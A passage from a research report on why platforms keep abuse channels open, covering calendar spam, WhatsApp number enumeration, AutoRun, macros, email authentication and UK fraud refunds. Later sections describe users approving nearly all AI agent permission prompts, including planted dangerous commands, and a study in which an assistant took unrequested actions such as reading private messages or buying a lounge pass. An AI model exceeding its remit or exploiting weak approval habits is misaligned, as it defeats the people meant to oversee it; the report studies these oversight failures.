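O'Leary reported this on 8 March 2026. On 27 March a Google security engineer accepted the report, wrote "Nice catch!" and promised that the security team would work with the product team on it. Google rated the case urgent and severe. On 7 April Google told O'Leary in an automated message that the software was working as intended and that he would get no reward, though the product team might still fix the issue. When Lyons wrote on 18 June, 102 days after the report, the case was still open at its original rating and Google had not issued a fix.

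Google told The Register that there was no vulnerability, because an attacker would need access to an account that the customer had given administrator powers. That limit is real, and *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2026), an August analysis by the security company Varonis, also describes it. But it doesn't explain why Google's tracker still listed the case as accepted, urgent work. The most likely explanation is that the engineer, the reward panel and the product team were answering different questions, and nobody had to reconcile their answers.

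### What a disclosure deadline can do

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw gives the company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix, and then publishes the details. The Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings on to companies, allows 120 days. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories, spread across the quarters since 2016. For flaws that companies fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year.

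Those medians are just under the deadline, which suggests that many companies time their fixes to meet it. But the program may have chosen a deadline that companies could usually meet. Chrome's shorter times show that a well-organised team doesn't need 120 days to fix a typical browser flaw.

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a company because publication would tell attackers something they don't know. Deadlines work poorly against calendar spam because the spammers already know about the open default. The finder is also waiting for a decision rather than a patch, and the company can reply that it made that decision long ago. Publication can still embarrass the company, but newspapers had already been describing calendar spam for years. The difference is one of degree, though, since a deadline did help close one abuse channel at WhatsApp.

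### WhatsApp's contact lookup

When somebody installs WhatsApp and gives it permission, the app sends the phone numbers in their address book to WhatsApp's servers, which return the ones that have accounts, so new users can find their friends at once. But WhatsApp cannot tell whether a number came from a real address book. Someone can generate millions of numbers, send them all and keep the ones that belong to WhatsApp users, often with a profile picture. Spammers and scammers could use the list because each number on it probably belongs to an active phone. In a country that bans WhatsApp, the list would also identify people who are breaking the ban.

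This is almost exactly the example Google uses to explain an abuse risk. Warnings go back to 2012, when researchers checked 10 million numbers in less than two and a half hours and found 21,095 WhatsApp accounts. In 2017 Loran Kloeze showed that a script using WhatsApp's web version could collect users' pictures and online status. According to VICE, Facebook told him this was outside the scope of its reward program. A WhatsApp spokesperson said the company had measures to identify and block such collection.

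Research published in 2021 found that those measures were weak. Another team checked 50.5 million US numbers over 34 days and found 5 million accounts. This time Facebook paid a reward and improved its defences. The company evidently saw the problem differently than it had in 2017, though the lookup still worked in much the same way.

Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues in Vienna ran the largest test, described in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025). They generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers for 245 countries and checked which had WhatsApp accounts. They did this between December 2024 and April 2025 from a single university server, using unofficial software that contacted WhatsApp's servers directly. They could check more than 100 million numbers an hour, and found 3.5 billion accounts. WhatsApp never blocked the server's address, and nobody from Meta, Facebook's parent company,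 used the contact address the team had provided for complaints. The earlier teams had used the official app, so WhatsApp may have limited lookups in the app while leaving the direct route open.

The Vienna team had reported the missing limits before it began, and it published a log of what followed:

| Date | What the researchers did | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Reported that WhatsApp's servers barely limited requests | Promised on 24 September to forward the paper to engineers |
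| 28 March 2025 | Warned that people could check phone numbers in bulk | Marked the report as a duplicate two days later |
| 14 April 2025 | Reported that they had done this on a large scale | Sent a general questionnaire, then closed the report as "not applicable" |
| 16 April 2025 | Reopened the report and gave the speed | Replied that a member of the security team had made an initial evaluation |
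| 29 May 2025 | Asked for news | Apologised for the delays |
| 22 August 2025 | Sent the finished paper, to appear on 4 September | Asked on 30 August for a postponement and a call |
| Early October 2025 | Confirmed that the new limits worked | |

The "duplicate" label may have done the most damage. Companies use it to keep two teams from working on the same flaw. But the original report had been waiting for over six months, so labeling the urgent warning a duplicate tied it to a case that nobody seemed to be pursuing. Five months later, Meta was meeting with the researchers within days of their planned publication date.

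A simple cap on requests was not enough, because ordinary users' phones look up the same contacts repeatedly, and a cap low enough to stop someone building a list of numbers would also interrupt ordinary use. List-builders look up a huge number of strangers, so WhatsApp now estimates how many different numbers each account has looked up over its lifetime and uses that estimate in software that tries to detect list-builders early. It also limits how many profile pictures and "about" texts an account can collect. The limits stop bulk collection, but people can still look up the numbers of their own contacts.

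Meta closed the bulk-lookup channel about six weeks after receiving a publication date, which was about 13 years after the 2012 study and 13 months after the Vienna team's first report. That comparison overstates the deadline's effect, because Meta says it was already building some of the defences, and Gegenhuber and colleagues agree that their work only accelerated those. In a statement the University of Vienna released, a WhatsApp vice president also said the company had found no evidence of malicious use. Still, the fix was possible within weeks once the right people were paying attention. Meta acknowledged that it needed to "improve our internal triage process" to respond faster to complex academic reports.

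Cost alone doesn't explain this delay well. Meta's engineering costs can't have changed much between July 2025, when the researchers confirmed that the method still worked, and October. The prospect of bad publicity grew, which raised Meta's own expected losses. But the first report seems to have stalled before anyone who could weigh those losses had understood it.

### More flaws than people to fix them

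AI has made flaws much easier to find, which puts more pressure on the people who triage and fix them. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the CVE catalogue from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. They found no clear change in how long companies take to fix flaws. The Zero Day Initiative's most recent median fix time was 148 days, above its deadline, but it covered only 28 fixed cases. Chrome fixed flaws from reports that credited an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days, faster than flaws from other outside reports, but the tracker doesn't include the reason.

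The strain is clearer in the share of reported flaws that get fixed. Google's Big Sleep project uses AI to find flaws and sends outside maintainers a small number of selected reports. By October 2026, maintainers had fixed 82 of its 87 flaws, compared with between 5% and 26% of those from programs that sent reports in bulk. The 26% belongs to syzbot, an automated tool that predates this generation of AI, so the gap isn't new. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programs differ in the severity and age of their flaws, so the method of reporting may not fully explain the gap.

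Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. By November 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about 12%.

The share was 25% for flaws that an outside firm reviewed before Anthropic reported them and 5% for flaws that Anthropic sent directly. Review may help maintainers by letting them spend their time on the fix instead of checking that the flaw is real. The reviewed flaws may also have been older or more serious.

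Deadlines become less effective when so many reports arrive at once. By July, more than 150 findings in the ledger had passed Anthropic's disclosure deadline without an update from the company, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Publishing the details of flaws that volunteers haven't had time to fix would mainly help attackers, so finders have good reason to hesitate. But waiting has also become riskier, because other people with similar tools may find the same flaw. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the PHP programming language within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date.

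Triage is also a bottleneck. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that the queue at Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs for other companies, grew by 334% in three weeks. Cantina, another such service, now asks researchers for a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their rewards in January 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports.

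Stricter rules can also keep out good reports. GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but reviewers closed the reports without a reward because they wanted proof that GitGuardian could have obtained only by mounting a real attack. Oyama and colleagues modelled the trade-off as a race between researchers and attackers to find the same flaws. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reviewing reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by about 9%, because attackers reach more flaws first. The company gains only when reviewing is so expensive that the savings exceed the losses from extra attacks.

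Reports of feature abuse probably do worse in these queues because they are harder to prove with a short demonstration and often have no severity rating, though no source measures this effect. AI may relieve some of the pressure by writing fixes as well as finding flaws. Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. But AI-written code won't solve the calendar problem, since Google already has a safer setting.

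## What do ordinary users lose when a channel is closed?

A safer default can make people miss meetings they wanted. Job candidates, for example, have usually never dealt with a recruiter's scheduling system. If their calendars accept events only from known senders, the interview doesn't appear. GoodTime, which makes scheduling software for recruiters, explains that candidates must click a button to confirm that they know the sender. A clinic or a new client would have the same problem. According to the usability explanation for long delays, platforms hesitate because honest strangers use abuse channels too, so closing one hurts some of the people it is meant to protect.

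This is a good reason to let people accept strangers' invitations if they want to, but a weaker reason to make acceptance the default for everyone.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of people receives 1,000 calendar invitations in a month, 800 from known senders and 200 from strangers. The open setting puts all 1,000 straight onto their calendars, while a known-senders rule leaves the 200 from strangers in email until the recipients confirm them.

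Suppose people overlook one in ten of those emails, and missing a genuine meeting costs $50. Each genuine invitation the rule delays then costs $5 on average. A spam event costs $1 on average, because one recipient in 1,000 loses $900 and everyone loses ten cents' worth of time.

| Spam among the 200 invitations from strangers | Genuine invitations delayed | Meetings missed | Cost of missed meetings | Spam losses avoided |
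|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 18 | $900 | $20 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | $500 | $100 |
| 180 | 20 | 2 | $100 | $180 |

The rule keeps all spam off calendars in every row, but with these figures it is worth having only when spam makes up more than five in six invitations from strangers, as in the last row. An open default can therefore be reasonable while spam is rare and become unreasonable as spam grows, even though the feature hasn't changed.

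Nobody seems to have measured what share of invitations are malicious. It has almost certainly risen in 2026, since genuine invitations can't have grown as fast as the malicious ones Check Point counted.

The result also depends on how easy it is to confirm a genuine invitation. If people overlooked only one email in 100, the rule would do more good than harm once spam made up more than a third of strangers' invitations. Google has already made confirmation somewhat easier. When its known-senders setting keeps an event off the calendar, the recipient gets an email even if the organiser chose not to send one, according to 9to5Google. Mount Holyoke College tells its staff and students that they can approve all future invitations from a sender at the same time. Grossi suggests that people at Brown who depend on outside invitations use a filter to collect them under a separate label.

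The example leaves out a small loss of privacy, because Google warns that the setting might reveal to senders that they aren't in the recipient's contacts. It also averages over people who would lose very different amounts. Someone looking for work could lose a job offer, while someone who never gets invitations from strangers loses nothing. That is a reason to let people choose, but most will probably keep the company's default.

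### What an option achieves

An optional protection reaches only people who know about it. The Tom's Hardware editor who found an advertisement on his calendar wrote that the problem had existed for many years, but he had learned of it only a few days earlier. He then switched to the "known senders" option. If an editor at a technology site hadn't heard of the problem, many other users probably haven't either.

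Google doesn't appear to have published how many people have turned the option on. If 5% of users had, and spam reached everyone equally, 95% of spam events would still appear on calendars.

Low uptake wouldn't show that users prefer to be open to strangers. People do change settings when the change saves them trouble straight away. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, used to ask permission before many of its actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of its command-line users had written a rule that let it run practically any command without asking. These users are mostly programmers, who are comfortable with settings, and the rule removed an interruption they met many times a day. A calendar user who turns on a protection may never notice the difference.

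Google has since taken the same approach in Google Chat, its messaging service. A setting announced on 17 December 2025 lets users accept invitations only from known senders, for one-to-one conversations, group spaces or both (Google, 2025), but by default anyone can still send one. Google has a stronger reason to leave the default open here than in its calendar, because the stricter Chat setting sends strangers' invitations to spam, where users can easily miss genuine ones. But it could have built a less strict version, as it did for the calendar, and made that the default.

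Changing a default also harms some users. If Google made known senders the default for everyone, job seekers who never open the settings page would be among those who missed invitations. They would still get an email with a button to click, so they would have a chance to notice the problem and fix it. Under the open default, users may not learn they had a choice until they get a fake receipt.

### Did the predicted disruption arrive?

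Some Google Calendar users seem to have had the safer default already. The scheduling company Cal.com reports in *Google’s new spam policy may be affecting your invitations* that Google was "seemingly auto-opting people" into the known senders setting. Ray M dates the change to April 2023 in *Google Calendar Invitations*, a help page for an appointment-booking tool. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, describes known senders as the default for everyone.

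This conflicts with accounts from Brown University and others, which give "From everyone" as the default. Figueiredo writes in *Google Calendar "Unknown senders" email invitations* that the setting is on by default "for some users", which could reconcile them. Google may have switched some accounts without announcing it, or the scheduling companies may have seen customers whose employers had changed the default. Either way, some people who have never opened the settings page are better protected than the published default suggests.

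The disruption these companies describe is modest. The first time people book a meeting through Cal.com, they have to click twice before it appears on their calendar. Cal.com and Calendly both worry about no-shows, but neither gives a figure for missed meetings. Both benefit from open calendars, so they would have reason to publish a large figure if they had one. They advise switching the setting back to "everyone", which lets in scammers as well as customers.

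Other closures caused less trouble because the company or regulator found a way to tell abusers from honest users. WhatsApp's limits on bulk lookups still let people find their own contacts, and Ofcom's first rule on foreign calls exempted the mobile numbers that travellers lawfully show. The known-senders rule is cruder because it treats a recruiter and a scammer alike until the recipient responds.

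Objections sometimes make a company retreat, as Microsoft briefly did in 2022 after it began blocking macros, the small programs inside Office documents. Cases like this support the usability explanation. But it is easy to predict disruption, and companies rarely publish what happened afterwards.

### Asking the user every time

Instead of choosing a default, a company can show a warning or ask the user to approve each risky action. This keeps the feature open and seems to leave the decision with the person who knows most about it, but researchers have long doubted that it does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises the older studies. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tended to accept a consent box out of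 habit if it looked like ones they already knew. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study was more encouraging because it found that the effect of warnings depended strongly on their design.

AI agents ask for approval far more often than an app does at installation. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of its permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are for harmless commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, so they evidently object when they have something substantial to read.

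Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who were doing a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% refused when they had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

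The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because agents that stop less often get more work done. Among business customers, users of auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes.

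Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar habits in self-reported data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default, with more than one answer allowed. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most respondents (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra powers, which are riskier. Anthropic's result suggests that this selective attention doesn't work well once the requests start to seem alike.

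People do better when they get few requests and can understand them. Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant for a simulated day. The assistant tried to take 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. The figure is about 68% if we exclude a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed.

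That is far better than 13.6%, but differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of what each action would do and had no other task to distract them. Programmers often see only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that didn't make the effect clear. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

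Letting people set rules in advance didn't solve the problem either. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, even though it saw fewer requests than people who reviewed every action individually. The comparison is imperfect because Yan added some of the group's members after random assignment. Still, "ask" is the natural choice for anyone who hasn't decided, and it only postpones the decision until they are busier.

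A company can point to a prompt as a protection while knowing that most people will click through it. Labels have a similar weakness. In Australia, texts from honest businesses may also carry the name "Unverified". Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user had already chosen a different default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In its experiment, auto mode missed about one dangerous command in nine.

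### Convenience or revenue?

A company that earns money from an open channel has a strong incentive to talk about its users' convenience instead. Outsiders often can't tell which motive is behind the decision to keep it open. Anthropic's change doesn't help to separate the two, because fewer interruptions please users and also let them do more with a product they pay for. Telling the motives apart requires cases where convenience and revenue favor different decisions.

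Checking every advertiser to stop scam ads on Meta would inconvenience honest businesses. But Meta limited its vetting team by how much revenue the team's work could lose, whether from scammers or from honest advertisers. A company mainly worried about honest users would want to know how many of them it had blocked, and for how long.

Revenue is a less obvious motive for Google Calendar's open default, though Google may benefit indirectly if easy invitations attract more users. Convenience may well be the real reason, but Google could still be overestimating how much of it users would lose if the default changed.

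The best evidence would be a trial in which Google switched a random sample of accounts to known senders and told people how to switch back. Google could then compare missed invitations and reported spam with those of unchanged accounts, and count how many people switched back. If hardly anyone did and few meetings were missed, convenience would be a poor reason to keep the default. If Google has already switched some accounts, it may have much of this information. Brown and Mount Holyoke, which made the same change, could also provide evidence.

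## What has made companies close a channel at last?

Microsoft has twice switched off a popular feature for almost everyone because criminals were abusing it, and both times attacks through that feature fell by more than half. Each time, Microsoft had already offered the safer behaviour as an option that users had to find for themselves, much as Google does with its known-senders setting. Similarly, the tools for detecting forged email were more than a decade old when Google and Yahoo began to require them in 2024.

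### Windows AutoRun

AutoRun started a program automatically when somebody put a disc or drive into a Windows computer, so people didn't have to look for the installer on a new CD. After USB drives became popular, malware began copying itself onto them along with the small file that told Windows what to run. Anyone who plugged an infected drive into a second computer could infect that one too. Panda Security's *Microsoft's 6-year long open door to malware* dates the start of this abuse to 2005.

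Careful users couldn't reliably protect themselves. Microsoft offered a way to turn AutoRun off in 2008, but a US government alert, US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly*, warned that neither of the relevant Windows settings fully disabled it.

In late 2008 the Conficker worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, began using AutoRun on a large scale. When someone inserted an infected drive, Windows showed what looked like the usual option to open the folder and view its files, but choosing it installed the worm. On 28 April 2009 Microsoft announced that AutoRun would no longer work from USB drives in its next operating system, Windows 7. Microsoft said it made the change because AutoRun malware had increased since the start of that year (*Changes in Windows to meet changes in threat landscape*, 2009). Dark Reading (2009) wrote that it "took a high-profile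 malware attack" to prompt the change.

People with older versions of Windows waited much longer. Microsoft released the same change for Windows XP and Vista on 25 August 2009, according to Microsoft's *Autorun*, but users had to find and download it. The company didn't start sending it out through Windows Update until 8 February 2011, first as an optional update and later as an automatic one, according to Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011). The optional update came 22 months after the announcement and five to six years after the abuse began.

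Adam Shostack, a Microsoft program manager, explained the wait on the day of the update in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* (2011). He wrote that some of Microsoft's partners made devices that relied on AutoRun and needed time to adapt. He also declined to call AutoRun a vulnerability, because "it's by design", so Microsoft labelled the update "non-security". Tenable said much the same about calendar spam in 2019. Panda Security suspected that Microsoft had left XP exposed to sell newer versions of Windows, but it offered no evidence, and Microsoft eventually protected XP users for free.

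The update seems to have worked quickly. According to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011), its removal tool found 59% fewer infections per scanned XP computer in May 2011 than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Vista. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) gives a larger fall, from a peak of about 1.8 million infections in June 2010 to just over 400,000 in May 2011. That comparison starts from the peak, eight months before the update, so it overstates the update's effect. The malware could also spread in other ways, and Microsoft didn't know how each computer was infected. But such a steep fall after Microsoft closed one route suggests that many infections had come through it.

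Microsoft left AutoRun working for CDs and DVDs because it had seen no malware using them. Attackers could still use USB drives if they found another way to run their code. In 2010 the Stuxnet worm spread from USB drives without AutoRun, through an ordinary flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. Microsoft promptly patched that flaw.

### Office macros

Criminals have hidden malware in Office macros since the 1990s. For years Office showed a warning when a document contained macros, with a button to enable them, and attackers wrote documents that persuaded readers to press the button. Starting with Office 2016, Microsoft let administrators block macros in files from the internet, but small businesses and home users rarely had an administrator to do it.

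In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Windows already labeled these files with the Mark of the Web, and Office would now refuse to run macros in files with that label. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that the new warning has no button to enable them. A user who trusts the file has to open its properties and tick a box marked "Unblock". People who need macros can still use them, but a scammer has to talk the victim through several steps instead of one click.

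Microsoft described macros as a common way for criminals to get into a computer and install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. It did not blame any single attack. Businesses, which are Microsoft's paying customers, are frequent victims of ransomware.

The change disrupted many organisations that kept shared documents on cloud services, including Microsoft's own, because Office treated these as files from the internet. After they complained, Microsoft withdrew the block in July 2022. Security experts objected, and on 20 July Microsoft announced that it would resume the block. Ducklin (2022), in *Office macro security*, quotes the company as saying that it had improved its instructions for people who stored files on shared services. So the main remedy was to explain the existing exceptions better. Microsoft extended the block to its slowest-updating business customers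 in January 2023 and to its Project software in August 2024. The block doesn't apply to Office on a Mac.

Attackers began to leave before the block reached most users. The email security company Proofpoint reports in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) that the use of macro attachments in the attacks it analysed fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Microsoft had announced a block on an older type of Excel macro that October. Proofpoint attributes the fall to Microsoft's two announcements, though the figures also vary with the activity of a few large criminal groups. IBM also measured a 93% fall over a year in spam carrying macro documents in 2023.

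The attackers switched to other file types. Proofpoint counted 175% more campaigns using shortcut files or container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, over the same eight months. Containers helped because Windows labelled the container as coming from the internet but not the document inside it, so Office didn't block the macros. Campaigns with shortcut files grew by 1,675%, though without a starting number it's hard to tell how many there were.

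No single technique replaced macros. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals trying one method after another and copying what seemed to work, which must have taken them time. SC Media, citing Microsoft's threat report, reported that by 2025 the most common way into a victim's computer was ClickFix, which accounted for 47% of the cases Microsoft counted. ClickFix uses a fake error message that tells victims to fix a problem by pasting a command into their computer. It needs no attachment, and it was still in heavy use when Microsoft (2026) published its next report. The macro block clearly reduced macro attacks, but nobody has shown that it reduced the number of people who installed malware.

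### Forged email

Email has the same weakness as the phone network, because the sender writes the address that appears in the "From" line. Three standards let the recipient's email provider check that address. SPF, published in 2006, lets the owner of an internet domain list the servers that may send mail for it. With DKIM (2007), the sending server signs each message. DMARC (2012) ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

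The standards spread slowly because each was of little use until many companies adopted it. If many honest companies don't authenticate their mail, an email company can't reject unauthenticated messages without blocking genuine ones. Phone companies have the same problem with unsigned calls, but no phone company receives enough of the country's calls to make the others sign theirs.

Google could dictate terms to senders because most businesses need Gmail to accept their messages. In 2022 it began requiring some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail addresses. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the number of unauthenticated messages its users received then fell by 75%. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for large senders, which Morby (2026) calls the biggest change for bulk email in more than a decade.

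Under those rules, anyone sending at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses has had to authenticate them since February 2024. These senders must also make it easy to unsubscribe and avoid sending unwanted mail. Google enforced the rules in stages, starting with temporary errors that gave senders time to correct their systems, as HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* describes. It did not step up enforcement, including permanent rejections, until November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

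Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains added authentication records in the first 60 days of 2024. Valimail sells authentication services, but it also cites Google's own results for 2024, which show 65%, or 265 billion, fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users. If both numbers describe the same fall, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still reached Gmail users that year. Microsoft introduced a similar rule in May 2025 for mail to its consumer addresses, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail.

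These figures measure compliance by senders, and fraud may have fallen much less. A scammer can register a domain that resembles a bank's and authenticate every message from it, just as a robocaller can rent a number and get an A attestation. Senders can also meet the bulk rules while using their DMARC record to request no action against forgeries. The channel is therefore still partly open, more than a decade after DMARC appeared.

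### Making banks repay victims

A liability shift moves a loss from the victim to a company able to prevent it. The best-measured example is the British rule on authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Many large banks had followed a voluntary refund code since 2019. In 2023 the code's members repaid 68% of the money their customers lost, while firms outside it repaid 17%.

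Since October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator has required firms to repay eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The victim's bank and the firm that received the money each pay half. Previously the receiving firm generally paid nothing, even if it had opened an account for a criminal. In the decision rule set out earlier, this change raised the receiving firm's own losses without changing the cost of prevention.

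Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that monthly losses were about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a saving of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group to compare with, and its best evidence comes from differences between firms. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, but that probably doesn't explain falls this large at all five.

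The regulator had also begun in October 2023 to publish each large bank's record on fraud and refunds. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but Frontier found little evidence that publication led them to do more to prevent fraud or caused customers to leave. Notifying internet providers about forged packets had been similarly ineffective.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports that scams fell by nearly 35,000. Frontier's figures show scam payments falling from about 39,600 a month to about 34,700, so the regulator may have mistaken the new monthly level for the size of the fall.

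Whether the rule was worth its cost depends on where the scammers went:

| Frontier's estimate, per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in losses covered by the rule | £73 million |
| Extra fall expected once slow claims arrive | £18 million |
| Rise in losses on international payments, which the rule doesn't cover | £39 million |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | £44 million to £56 million |
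| Net result | Between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million |

The table counts the whole rise in international losses as an effect of the rule. If the rule caused none of that rise, the gain would be £35 million to £47 million. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. But that growth began before the rule, and Frontier's main figures already include many of these payments. Frontier believes the true result is positive because fraud would have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but Frontier couldn't estimate how much fraud would have grown.

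Some people worried that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless or encourage false claims. Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first 18 months, firms repaid 88% of the money lost in eligible scams, or £316 million, and refused only 3% of claims for customer carelessness. Confirmed false claims made up 0.5% of claims by value in Frontier's data. But banks told Frontier that carelessness was hard to prove, and only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025. Carelessness could still increase as more people learn of the guarantee.

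The banks object mainly that the rule makes the wrong companies pay. UK Finance (2026), their trade association, responded to Frontier's report by saying that repayment "is not stopping fraud" and that most scams start online or through telecoms. Computer Weekly reports that the association puts the share starting on social media alone at 66%. A refund from a bank costs Meta nothing, so the rule doesn't change Meta's reasons for accepting scam ads. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the association asks Ofcom to impose tougher fraud prevention duties on online platforms, with the strictest for the largest.

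UK Finance also points out that reported losses rose in 2025, by 19% to £576.4 million according to Seers of Reuters. But UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier dates it by when the payment was made. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so many of the 2025 claims probably concern payments from before the rule. The same delay weakens Frontier's result, because Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Its figures are good evidence of a fall in scams that people discover quickly, but they provide little evidence about investment fraud.

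According to Seers, Britain was still the only country to compel refunds for this kind of fraud in mid-2026. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, is narrower. It covers phishing, in which the victim enters bank details on a fake website. The bank bears the whole loss if it failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending immediate alerts about outgoing payments. If the bank complied but the phone company failed in one of its duties, such as blocking texts from unapproved aggregators, the phone company pays. If both complied, the victim gets nothing. The framework excludes victims who send the money themselves, as in fake job and shopping scams, so it can explain only a small part of the fall in Singapore's scam cases in 2025.

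Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, lets the government impose duties to prevent and disrupt scams on digital platforms, the companies British banks complain about, as well as on banks and phone companies. Serious failures can bring fines of about A$50 million. A victim can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties but has no automatic right to a refund. Australian banks had argued that automatic refunds would attract scammers, while consumer groups wanted the British model. The duties take effect only as the government brings each industry under the law, so results will take longer to appear than they did in Britain.

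### Which triggers recur

| Channel | How long the abuse or its remedy was known | Main trigger | Measured effect | Where attackers went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRun on USB drives | 5 to 6 years | Conficker worm | Infections per computer down 59% on XP and 74% on Vista | Other flaws, on an unknown scale |
| Office macros | More than 20 years | Accumulated ransomware attacks | Macro attachments down about 66% in eight months | Container and shortcut files, then ClickFix |
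| Forged email | About 12 years from DMARC to the 2024 rules | Google and Yahoo's power over senders | Unauthenticated messages to Gmail down 65% | Probably authenticated lookalike domains |
| British payment fraud | About 5 years from voluntary code to compulsory refunds | A rule that moved the loss | Losses down about 21% | International payments, up to £39 million a year |

In all four cases, a technical fix existed before the company closed the channel, and the company wasn't waiting for a cheaper one. Sometimes the fix came to disrupt honest users less over time. Device makers, for example, used the 22 months before the AutoRun update to find alternatives. WhatsApp's limits on bulk lookups may be a partial exception, since its engineers had to develop a new way of counting lookups.

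A visible disaster can make a company act, but it doesn't ensure that the company closes the channel completely. Conficker led Microsoft to change Windows 7 within months, before many people used the system or could miss the old behaviour. XP users had to wait almost two more years. The false Biden calls of January 2024 were also a visible disaster, but no phone company could stop false numbers across the whole network.

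In all four cases, someone had the power to impose a remedy on everyone. Microsoft had it over Windows and Office, Google and Yahoo over people who send mail to their users, and the regulator over British payment firms. That power isn't enough, since Google could change its calendar's default tomorrow but hasn't. Who is burdened by the change and who benefits also seem to matter. Gmail's rules put most of the work on senders and gave Google cleaner inboxes. The macro block annoyed Microsoft's business customers but also protected them from ransomware. A safer calendar default would inconvenience some of Google's own users and bring the company little benefit.

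When a company that could close a channel gains too little from doing so, the law has to give it a reason, as it did for Meta in Taiwan and for the British firms that received stolen money. These laws worked because they attached a cost to each unverified ad or each refund, which firms could compare with the cost of prevention. But they had little effect beyond what they covered, and some of the harm moved there, as happened with the ads that Taiwan blocked. British losses on international payments nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025.

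Displacement was far from complete where anyone could measure it in money. Even if the British rule caused the entire £39 million rise in international losses, that rise offset only about half of the £73 million saved. The displaced share may be higher for Office macros, because the criminals who sent them were organised and skilled enough to switch methods. A business that blocked macros in 2022 still had to deal with shortcut files that year and ClickFix by 2025.

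## How do agent exploits work, and which parts can be fixed?

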